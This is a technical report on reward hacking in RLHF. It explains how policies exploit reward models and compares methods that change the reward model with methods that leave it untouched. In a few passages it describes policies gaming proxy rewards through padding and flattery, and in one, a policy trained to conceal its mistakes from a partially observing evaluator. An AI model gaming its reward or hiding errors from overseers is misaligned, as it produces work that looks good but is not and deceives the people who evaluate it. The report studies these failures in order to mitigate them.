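# Ante-hoc and Post-hoc Protection Against Reward Hacking: Changing the Reward Model or Leaving It Untouched

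## How a policy is trained against a reward model, and how it comes to exploit it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to compare answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the outcome of those comparisons, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that trains against it for long enough tends to drift towards responses that score well but are not good. This failure is called reward hacking, or reward overoptimisation. Protections against it fall into two groups. Ante-hoc methods change the reward model's data, training or architecture, or the number of reward models. Post-hoc methods leave the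 finished reward model unchanged and act only while the language model trains against it.

### The three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT from GPT-3.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained language model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that continues a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany and Italy. Fine-tuning corrects this by training the model to imitate good responses. The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors to write such responses and trained the model to reproduce them on about 13,000 prompts.

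Contractors then ranked four to nine responses from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. The team trained the reward model on the pairwise comparisons in these rankings, six from a ranking of four responses and 36 from a ranking of nine.

The last step is policy optimisation. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and a completion is one response drawn from it. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It produces completions for a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring completions more likely. No person looks at these completions during training, which saves the expense of human review but leaves errors in the score uncorrected.

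RLHF worked well enough that labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. By 2026 RLHF is one stage of a longer process, and Lambert places it alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF is used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

### From comparisons to a score

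The reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an account of pairwise choice from 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = eʳ, where r is a score that can take any value, turns this into

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A gap of zero between the scores means an even chance. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. To train the reward model, developers minimise the average of

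loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

over all comparisons, where x is the prompt, y⁺ the response that the labeller preferred and y⁻ the one that the labeller rejected. If the preferred response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores hard in the other direction. Only the gap matters: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

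The reward model is itself a language model with a different ending. Developers take the fine-tuned model, remove the final layer that produces word probabilities, and attach a linear layer with a single output, the reward head. The score is then

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b,

where h(x, y) is the list of numbers, or features, by which the network represents the prompt and response, w holds one weight for each feature, and b is a constant. A response whose features lie further along the direction w always scores higher, whether or not any labeller ever compared responses of that kind.

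Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, they trained reward models on the preferences of four-fifths of the labellers. The models predicted those labellers' preferences with 72% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with just under 70%. This is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, but the models still mispredicted more than a quarter of the comparisons.

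### From a score to a changed policy

Policy optimisation maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second. It is the average, over the policy's own completions, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and it is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the charge. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps completions similar to those on which the reward model trained.

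The algorithm improves this objective in small steps along the policy gradient:

gradient = average of A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x).

The first factor, A, is the advantage, which is the score of completion y minus the average score for its prompt. The second factor is the change in the policy's parameters that would make y more likely. The update makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the effect is stronger the further A is from zero.

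InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network to estimate the average. Many current systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several completions for the same prompt and takes their mean. In the simplified variant Dr.GRPO, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) set out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nothing else remains when each batch serves for a single update. With K completions,

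Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_K) / K.

Suppose the policy produces four summaries of one article, A to D, and leave the KL term aside. The reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. Their mean is 0.75, which gives the advantages in the third column below. Now suppose summary C is long and padded, and the reward model overrates it by 1.4 points. This raises its score to 1.9 and the mean to 1.1.

| Summary | Score | Advantage | Score with the error | Advantage with the error |
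|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.25 | 2.0 | +0.9 |
| B | 1.0 | +0.25 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.9 | +0.8 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.5 | −1.6 |

The policy now becomes more likely to produce the padded summary and less likely to produce summary B, whose own score was correct. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the sign of the advantage decides the direction of the update, and that one large error can flip the signs of the other advantages in the group. An error that raised all four scores equally would do no harm, since it would cancel in the subtraction.

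### Reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that the reward model gives, and the true reward is the quality that the score should measure. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Some authors, including Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases in which the true reward falls.

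Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward may score just as well on new prompts, and the problem is what the score measures. Typical symptoms are wordy, confident answers that help no more than shorter ones, flattery of the user, and, in cruder cases, repetition of rare words that the reward model happens to score highly.

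Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by optimising several policies against one reward model, with different values of β, and asking labellers to compare each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions and their preferences moved in opposite directions.

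### Two sources of error

A reward model has some errors before any policy is trained against it, because it has limited capacity and learns from a limited number of comparisons with noisy labels. Stiennon and colleagues found one such error, a bias towards length, by having labellers edit summaries to improve them. When the improved summary was also shorter, people preferred it to the original 76% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

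Other errors appear only as the policy changes. The reward model was trained on completions from the fine-tuned model, and the policy's completions resemble those less with each update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data from the fine-tuned model cannot remove this problem. The paper compares θ°, the reward-model parameters that best fit human preferences on the fine-tuned model's completions, with θ*, the parameters that best fit them on the current policy's completions. By definition, θ° can do no better than θ* on the current completions, and in general the two match only at the first update. Even unlimited comparisons from the fine-tuned model would lead only to θ°. The argument assumes that no setting of the parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, since such a setting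 would be the best fit everywhere. That assumption is hard to dispute when a single score stands in for the judgement of many people.

A single flaw often has both sources. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit. This does little damage while answers stay within the usual range of lengths, but a great deal once the policy has learned to write answers three times as long.

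### The gold-model experiment

Studying reward hacking closely requires measuring the true reward at many points in many training runs, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model in place of human labellers. They chose the InstructGPT reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as the "gold" model and treated its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of completions, marking the higher-scoring completion in each pair as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score as optimisation proceeded.

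They optimised either by reinforcement learning with PPO, with β set to zero in most runs, or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n completions from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000.

In both cases the proxy score went on climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two simple curves fit the results:

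best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β′ d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β′ log d)

Here α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β′, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β′ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β′ − 1) and falls more gently. The reinforcement-learning formula gives an infinite slope at the origin, so it cannot be right for the very first steps. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it held.

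They interpreted the coefficients as reflecting two kinds of error. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, only a fixed share of any gain in the proxy is real. That share is the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the proxy. Such noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy but never makes it fall. They attributed the fall, and so most of β′, to the reward model's failures on completions unlike its training data. This is an interpretation of fitted curves, and it agrees with the later argument from θ° and θ*.

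Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every size while β′ shrank steadily as size increased, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas a single pass over four times as many improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence. This last finding is tentative because only two policy sizes were compared.

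The numbers come from the GPT-3 generation of models, but most later studies of reward hacking reuse the design. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the inquiry to methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Ono and colleagues took the gold reward from an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters for their smaller policies and from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for larger ones. In their summarisation runs with plain Dr.GRPO, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 and then collapsed. Over the same stretch, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own completions fell towards 50%, or chance, which directly shows the error caused by the policy's movement.

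### What a gold model cannot show about human judgement

These experiments treat the gold model's score as the true quality of an answer, even when that score is mistaken. Gao and colleagues report best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer "a sponge" receives a gold score of 0.48, while an answer about potholes, which the proxy selects from 30,000 candidates, receives 0.55. This is only one example, but a person would be unlikely to prefer the pothole answer, and the experiment records the change as an improvement.

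A gold model is also more consistent than people are. The labels from the one in the original experiment never conflicted, while InstructGPT's labellers disagreed on about one pair in four. The gold model is also a neural network much like the proxy, so the two may share weaknesses. A policy can exploit a shared weakness without lowering the gold score, and Gao and colleagues give this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings. The human measurements of Stiennon and colleagues make it unlikely that the rise and fall is an artefact of the design, but they do not show at what distance the peak would come with people as judges.

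The gold-model setup's largest omission is human labelling error. People sometimes choose a response that only looks like what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model trained on such judgements would score this as a success, and a proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would show no reward hacking.

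## What counts as leaving the reward model untouched, and what follows from it

This report follows Ono and colleagues in dividing protections into ante-hoc and post-hoc methods. They treat the two terms as the ends of an axis and describe one earlier method as "partially post-hoc".

### Where the terms come from

The terms "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" come from explainable AI, a field that tries to give people understandable reasons for a model's outputs. Ono and colleagues cite *Post-hoc vs ante-hoc explanations* (Retzlaff, Angerschmid and colleagues, 2024), a set of guidelines for data scientists. It examines six common explanation methods and provides a decision tree for choosing among them, based on a literature survey and interviews with five data scientists.

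*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a post-hoc explanation as one that comes after the model has made its decision and leaves the model's architecture unchanged. For example, a simpler second model can imitate the first. An ante-hoc explanation comes from a model whose own computation people can follow, so no second model is necessary. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that a post-hoc explanation may not match the real grounds of a prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to standard training, which optimises a model for prediction and does not support later explanation, so post-hoc methods can succeed but are not guaranteed to.

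Reward models are in a similar position. They are trained to rank pairs of responses and have no output that indicates how far to trust a score. The missing guarantee is more serious here because an explanation can be tested against the model it explains, while a protection against reward hacking has to match human judgement, which the reward model captures only imperfectly.

The line between ante-hoc and post-hoc is blurred even in explainable AI. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, give the example of a decision tree, a model that applies a series of simple tests. People can understand a small tree by reading it, but a very large one is too hard to follow, although an algorithm can extract short, accurate rules from it afterwards. Those rules are post-hoc in timing but can be as faithful as an ante-hoc explanation. Sokol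 and Vogt therefore ask where an explanation gets its information, which they compare to an existing idea called translucency. Translucency is high when an explanation uses the model's structure, parameters or training data, and low when it relies only on varying the inputs and observing the outputs. The same question is useful for protections against reward hacking.

### Three conditions in one definition

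Ono and colleagues call their own method, SignCert-PO, "entirely post-hoc". It gives less weight to completions whose advantage could easily change sign, and it needs only the reward model's current parameters and the policy's own completions. Their description combines three conditions:

- The reward model stays as it is.
- The method acts only during policy optimisation.
- The method uses nothing else from the reward model's training, in particular not the preference data.

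A method can meet some of these criteria and fail others. AdvPO, which makes the policy cautious where the reward model is uncertain, meets the first two. It fails the third because it estimates the uncertainty from the preference data, so Ono and colleagues call it partially post-hoc. The off-policy correction of Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama counts as ante-hoc, even though it acts while the policy trains, because it retrains the reward model.

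Stricter definitions avoid the confusion about time. A method is strictly post-hoc if the trained policy depends only on the finished reward model, the reference policy, the prompts and chance. A method is ante-hoc if it replaces the finished reward model with one or more others. AdvPO falls between the two because it keeps the reward model, but its trained policy also depends on the preference data.

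### A scale of access

Which methods a developer can use depends on their access to the reward model and its training data. A developer who pays for a reward model through an online service may see only its scores. One who downloads an open reward model also has its weights and can read its features, but often cannot get its training data. Ono and colleagues point out that this lack of data rules out AdvPO in many pipelines built on third-party reward models. The table orders the main families of methods by the access they need, and each level includes the access offered by the levels above it.

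| Access needed | What it reveals | Method families | Place in the two-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | How the reward model rates any response | KL penalties, reference resets, gradient regularisation, clipping or reshaping of scores | Post-hoc |
| Weights and features | How easily a change in the reward model would change a score | SignCert-PO, edits to the reward head | Post-hoc, though edits are disputable |
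| Preference data | Which kinds of response labellers compared | AdvPO | Between the two |
| New training or new labels | With new labels, what people prefer where the old data gave no answer | Changed losses and architectures, ensembles, off-policy correction, BSPO, fresh comparisons, counterfactual examples | Ante-hoc |

Wang and colleagues group the same methods by the cause of reward hacking that each addresses. The first group makes the reward less crude, for example by scoring several qualities separately. The second limits how hard or how far the policy optimises, and the third updates the evaluator alongside the policy. The second group contains KL limits, score reshaping, AdvPO and BSPO, which steers the policy away from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. This grouping is useful for asking why a method should work, but it puts together methods with very different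 requirements. A KL penalty needs only the reward model's scores, while BSPO, as Ono and colleagues classify it, needs a change to the reward model's training.

### Cases that strain the definition

The clearest disagreement is over ensembles. Ono and colleagues class them as ante-hoc because someone has to train several reward models. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, call ensembling a post-hoc correction. They want a new way of training reward models that directly limits the gap between the proxy and the true reward. An ensemble comes later than that, since it leaves the training loss unchanged and averages the scores of finished models. But a developer with one finished reward model has to train more on the preference data, so for them an ensemble is ante-hoc. Someone who downloads three public reward models can average their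 scores without training anything.

Edits to a finished model raise a different difficulty. Suppose a developer decides that the reward head overvalues some direction in the features, and subtracts a correction d from its weights w. The new score is

(w − d) · h(x, y) + b = r(x, y) − d · h(x, y).

The left side describes an edited reward model, and the right side describes an untouched one with a deduction applied during policy optimisation. Both give every response the same score and so train the same policy, which means that a definition separating them depends only on where the developer stored the correction. How the developer found d matters more. The developer might have needed only weights and features, or might have needed the preference data or new labels.

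The true reward can also enter through the choice of settings. Most post-hoc methods have a strength setting that someone has to choose. Ono and colleagues chose the settings of every method they compared, including their own, by the win rate under the gold reward model. This treats the methods equally, but it gives even a strictly post-hoc method some help from the true reward. A developer without a gold model would have to collect human judgements to choose the settings, or guess.

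Other fields hold different things fixed. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work with simulated robots and leave the trained policy unchanged. Their method plans each action at run time against unfavourable predictions from a learned model of the environment, with no further training. By that standard a KL penalty would not be post-hoc, since it acts while the policy trains. The method still requires several models of the environment to be trained beforehand, because it stops looking ahead when their predictions disagree. Without this check, it did worse than the unprotected policy in a test on a simulated robot arm.

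The split does not apply at all to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, since they have no separate reward model.

### What a fixed reward model cannot reveal

Strictly post-hoc methods share a limit, which follows from the definition in four steps. This is an informal argument, not a published theorem.

1. A strictly post-hoc method works from the finished reward model, the policies, the prompts and random draws.
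2. The same inputs lead to the same trained policy, or, if chance plays a part, to the same spread of possible policies.
3. More than one true reward is compatible with those inputs.
4. Some of the compatible true rewards disagree about which responses are better.

The method therefore produces the same policy whichever of these candidate true rewards is correct, though a policy that does well under one may do badly under another. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a and b, and that a is better by g points under one candidate and b is better by g points under the other. The trained policy gives response a with the same probability p in both cases. Compared with always giving the better response, it loses (1 − p)g on average in the first case and pg in the second. These losses add up to g, so at least one of them is g/2 or more. Reducing the loss in one case increases it in the other,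 so choosing p well requires an assumption about which case is more likely.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example that supports the third step. Suppose that the responses to a prompt fall into two groups, A and B, and that labellers only ever compared responses within a group. This can happen when raters judge logic by comparing pairs of answers that both show their reasoning, and judge concision by comparing pairs of direct answers. Adding M points to the score of every response in A and subtracting M from the score of every response in B shifts both scores in each labelled pair by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same, and so does the Bradley-Terry loss.

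Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the example to show that a reward model can fit its data perfectly and still be far from the true reward. Two opposite true rewards, one placing A well above B and the other placing B well above A, can also agree with every comparison used to train the same reward model. The model's scores and weights are the same in either case, so a developer cannot use them to tell which true reward is correct.

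Optimisation makes such an error expensive. The policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Suppose the reference policy writes A and B answers equally often, people prefer B, and the reward model mistakenly scores every A answer one point above every B answer. With β = 0.25, the odds of an A answer rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the policy writes A answers 98% of the time. With β = 1, the factor is about 2.7 and the share is 73%. The stronger penalty limits the damage from the mistake, but it would limit the benefit by just as much if A answers really were one point better.

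One objection to the first step is that the policy is itself a source of information. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may recognise a bad answer that the reward model overrates. Wang and colleagues describe systems in which one model both writes responses and judges them. The argument still applies to a method that relies on the policy's judgement in this way. Such a method assumes that the policy judges correctly where the reward model does not.

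The argument concerns the worst case, so it does not show that post-hoc methods fail in practice. Some true rewards are much more plausible than others, and a method with a good assumption about them can do well on most prompts. Loss is also measured against the best possible policy, so keeping the reference policy unchanged can count as a loss even though it makes nothing worse.

Several published results come close to this argument without stating it for post-hoc methods as a class. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies best-of-n sampling with a fixed, imperfect reward model. If ε measures the reward model's error, no choice of n guarantees a loss smaller than the order of ε^(2/3), and the loss can grow as n increases. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) constructs two true rewards that differ only on a subset of prompts where the feedback is biased, and derives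 a lower limit on the loss of any learner with a limited number of queries. That learner can ask for new labels, which a strictly post-hoc method cannot. Gaikwad also shows that if an oracle marks the prompts with biased feedback, the learner can concentrate its queries there and reduce the expected loss to a chosen level. Knowing where the errors lie is therefore useful, but post-hoc methods have to assume that knowledge.

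### What more data and new labels add

A defender of post-hoc methods can reply that most ante-hoc methods have the same problem. A new reward model trained on the old preference data is only another summary of the same comparisons. If two possible true rewards fit those comparisons equally well, no loss function or architecture can establish which is right, so the new model also depends on an assumption to choose between them. Using an ensemble, for instance, means assuming that its members make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble of similarly trained models grows, the policy approaches the one that suits their average reward, so any error they share remains. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) states that, for a given set of feedback, the worst-case error cannot be reduced below a certain level. The best remedy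 is more feedback, which may not be available.

This reply is correct about which way an error points, but the preference data can still show where errors are likely. In the example with two groups, the data show that labellers never compared an A answer with a B answer, which cannot be seen from the finished reward model. Ono and colleagues describe how to use the data for the reward head. For every training pair, they take the difference between the features of the preferred response and those of the rejected one. Together these differences show how firmly the comparisons fix the head's weights in each direction. In directions where the pairs hardly differed, the weights could have been different with little effect on the fit. SignCert-PO doesn't use the data, so it has to treat all directions as equally uncertain. If A and B answers differ in a direction that the pairs never covered, a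 method that uses the data could flag the gap between them as unreliable, though it still could not tell which kind people prefer.

New labels can show which group people prefer if they compare A answers with B answers. Suppose people prefer B by one point, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that B wins 73% of comparisons. After eleven independent comparisons between an A answer and a B answer, the majority favours B about 95% of the time. Thousands more comparisons within each group would not show which group people prefer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue from their example that labellers should also record how strongly they prefer a response. That might be useful, but the example does not require it. The example lacks comparisons between the groups, and the win rate in those comparisons would be enough to estimate the size of the gap.

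Counterfactual examples add information in another way. A developer takes an existing response, changes one attribute, such as its length, and specifies how the change should affect the score. If longer answers in the original data were also better informed, the data could not show whether labellers valued the length or the information. A pair of responses that differ only in padding separates the two. The developer has to decide that padding adds nothing, which is an assumption too, but other people can read and dispute it.

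New labels do not help when the evaluator still cannot see what the old labels missed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. In one of its examples, two courses of events look identical to the evaluator, but only one comes from a policy that hides its mistakes. Suppose the evaluator thinks concealment is 20% likely. A false reward that adds 4 points to the concealed course and subtracts 1 point from the open one changes the reward the evaluator expects by 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. The false reward therefore predicts every choice the evaluator makes as well as the true reward does, but a policy trained on it learns to hide its mistakes. More comparisons from the same evaluator cannot expose the error, because that would require seeing what the policy conceals.

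### The assumption behind each post-hoc family

Each post-hoc family relies on its own assumption about where the reward model goes wrong:

- **KL penalties and reference resets:** errors lie far from the reference policy.
- **Clipping and reshaping of scores:** errors lie at extreme scores.
- **Gradient regularisation:** errors lie at sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy changes the reward a great deal.
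- **SignCert-PO:** errors lie where a small change to the reward head would reverse the sign of a completion's advantage.

The proxy's falling accuracy in the summarisation runs of Ono and colleagues supports the assumption about distance. But some errors lie close to the reference policy. In the example with two groups, the reference policy already writes A answers half the time. A trained policy that switches entirely to A answers and changes nothing else has a KL divergence from the reference policy of log 2, about 0.7. The gold reward in the plain Dr.GRPO runs kept improving up to a divergence of around 100, so a limit loose enough to permit that improvement would also permit the complete switch to A. Clipping extreme scores would not reliably prevent the switch, since a one-point error can lie well within the normal range of scores.

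## Training a single reward model differently

When an error lies close to the reference policy and within the normal range of scores, the most direct fix is to improve the reward model. A developer with the preference data can add new training pairs, change the loss, train the reward model to withstand attacks, or retrain it as the policy changes. Researchers often judge the result by accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. A common test is RewardBench, a public set of pairs from chat, safety and reasoning tasks. Accuracy is easy to measure, but the reward model's purpose is to train a good policy, and in several of the studies below, accuracy and policy quality did not improve together.

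### Separating quality from style

To stop a reward model from mistaking length or formatting for quality, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add generated pairs in which the two come apart. Their method, called Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.
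2. The language model rewrites an existing answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, with as few other changes as possible. The better version counts as the preferred one.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so differences in length or polish should not affect the score.
4. They keep the generated pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong, and train a new reward model on these together with the original data.

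Preference pairs, whether original or generated, use the Bradley-Terry loss. Tied pairs use

tie loss = −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

where Δ is the gap between the two scores. This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The total is the preference loss plus λ times the tie loss, with λ set to 1. (The published formula has a minus sign before λ, but that would reward large gaps between tied answers, which is the opposite of the stated aim.)

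Developers using Crome don't have to name the flaws they want to remove, but they must trust both the rewrites and the list of qualities, because a quality missing from the list gets no pairs of its own. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the reward model's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes. The proof assumes that each rewrite changes one quality and leaves style unchanged. Real rewrites break this assumption, since a clearer answer may also be longer. The tied pairs partly make up for this, because they include the rewritten answers as well as the original ones.

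The filter in the fourth step may keep mislabeled pairs. If the language model produces a pair with the wrong label, a sound reward model's output will contradict the label, and the filter will keep the pair because of that mismatch. The researchers check the pairs before filtering, which reduces the risk but cannot remove it.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how well an answer reflects its prompt and build that measure into the loss. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the answer. An answer that addresses the request should make a good reconstruction possible. Padding and flattery look much the same whatever the request, so they should not help. The training set has 20,000 prompts with four answers each, from different sources, so that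 the answers to a prompt share its subject but differ in style. With s as the squared reconstruction error, the reward model's loss becomes

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k (s⁺ − s⁻) ),

where k sets the strength of the added term. If the preferred answer fits the prompt better than the rejected one, s⁺ − s⁻ is negative, the loss is higher, and the reward model learns more from the comparison. If the preferred answer fits worse, the reward model learns less.

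Lu and colleagues show that this makes the final score equal to the ordinary score minus k · s. The result holds exactly only if the reward model is flexible enough to represent the reconstruction error. In that case, subtracting k · s from the scores of a finished reward model would have the same effect. Any advantage of retraining must then come from how a real network generalises from limited data.

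The decoder detects style. Its reconstruction error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of 300 test cases. But it did no better than chance, at 48.7%, in telling the answers people preferred from those they rejected. The error can therefore correct for style but is almost no help in judging which answer is better.

Both studies trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and compared them with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from unrelated prompts to the training pairs. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs each model ranked correctly.

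| Study | Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Ordinary | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| | RRM | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| | Crome | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 85.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | Ordinary | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| | RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 84.4 |
| | Prompt reconstruction | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 85.4 |

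The two methods end at almost the same average. Crome's gain is larger mainly because its ordinary reward model, trained on different preference data, started 20 points lower on safety. Both methods lost a little accuracy on ordinary chat. Prompt reconstruction also lost accuracy on safety, where the right answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, and a refusal fits the prompt badly. Lu and colleagues switched off the added term for the worst such cases, about 7% of the training pairs, but this did not fully restore the lost accuracy. They also warn that an answer can be on topic and still be false.

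In tests of the version of the reward model that compares two answers directly, Crome was better than its competitors at ignoring superficial changes. It ranked more pairs correctly for 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, which rephrases the text or adds irrelevant material. Crome also raised this version's average RewardBench accuracy by 6.6 points over ordinary training. The gain was 4.5 points when Gemma-3-27B, a weaker open model, wrote the training pairs instead of Gemini.

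Both studies used only best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, and neither trained a policy by reinforcement learning. With 32 completions per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22%, and the rest were ties. Crome's lead grew as the number of completions rose from 4 to 32. In a similar test with harmful and harmless requests, the completions Crome chose complied with fewer of the harmful requests and did not refuse more of the harmless ones.

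Prompt reconstruction did less well. It raised accuracy over all RewardBench pairs from 83.2% to 86.8%, but when each reward model chose among eight completions per prompt, both got the same 40.99% win rate from the judge. With prompt reconstruction, the chosen answers were about 3% shorter, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

Best-of-n also puts little optimization pressure on a reward model. Choosing among 32 completions corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.5, and choosing among eight to about 1.2, far below the 100 or so at which the gold reward peaked in the runs of Ono and colleagues. These results are therefore weak evidence of how either reward model would perform over a long training run.

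### Limiting the spread of features

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, so training goes on widening it even for pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, examined where the extra width comes from. Without the constant b, the score is

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

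where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the weight vector and the feature vector, and ψ is the angle between them. The length of the weight vector stayed near its starting value of 1. The difference between the features of preferred and rejected responses kept growing, and it grew much more for some pairs than for others. Hong and colleagues argue that this uneven growth in the length of the feature vectors is the main source of overoptimisation, because it makes scores on unfamiliar responses unreliable.

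Their remedy adds one term to the loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²,

where a batch is the group of comparisons used in one training step. They describe the term as a penalty on extreme scores. As written, however, it does not penalise a pair with scores of +10 and −10, since these average to zero. It discourages the reward model from scoring both responses to a prompt high, or both low, because such shifts rarely cancel out across a batch. The spread of the features did fall in their experiments, so the term has the intended effect, but the explanation for it is incomplete.

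Hong and colleagues tested the method with a gold model called ArmoRM, reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and training responses from 17 language models. On new prompts, agreement between an ordinary reward model's rankings and the gold model's was 0.705, where 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from four language models that had not contributed to the training data. Training a policy causes the same kind of shift in the responses that the reward model scores.

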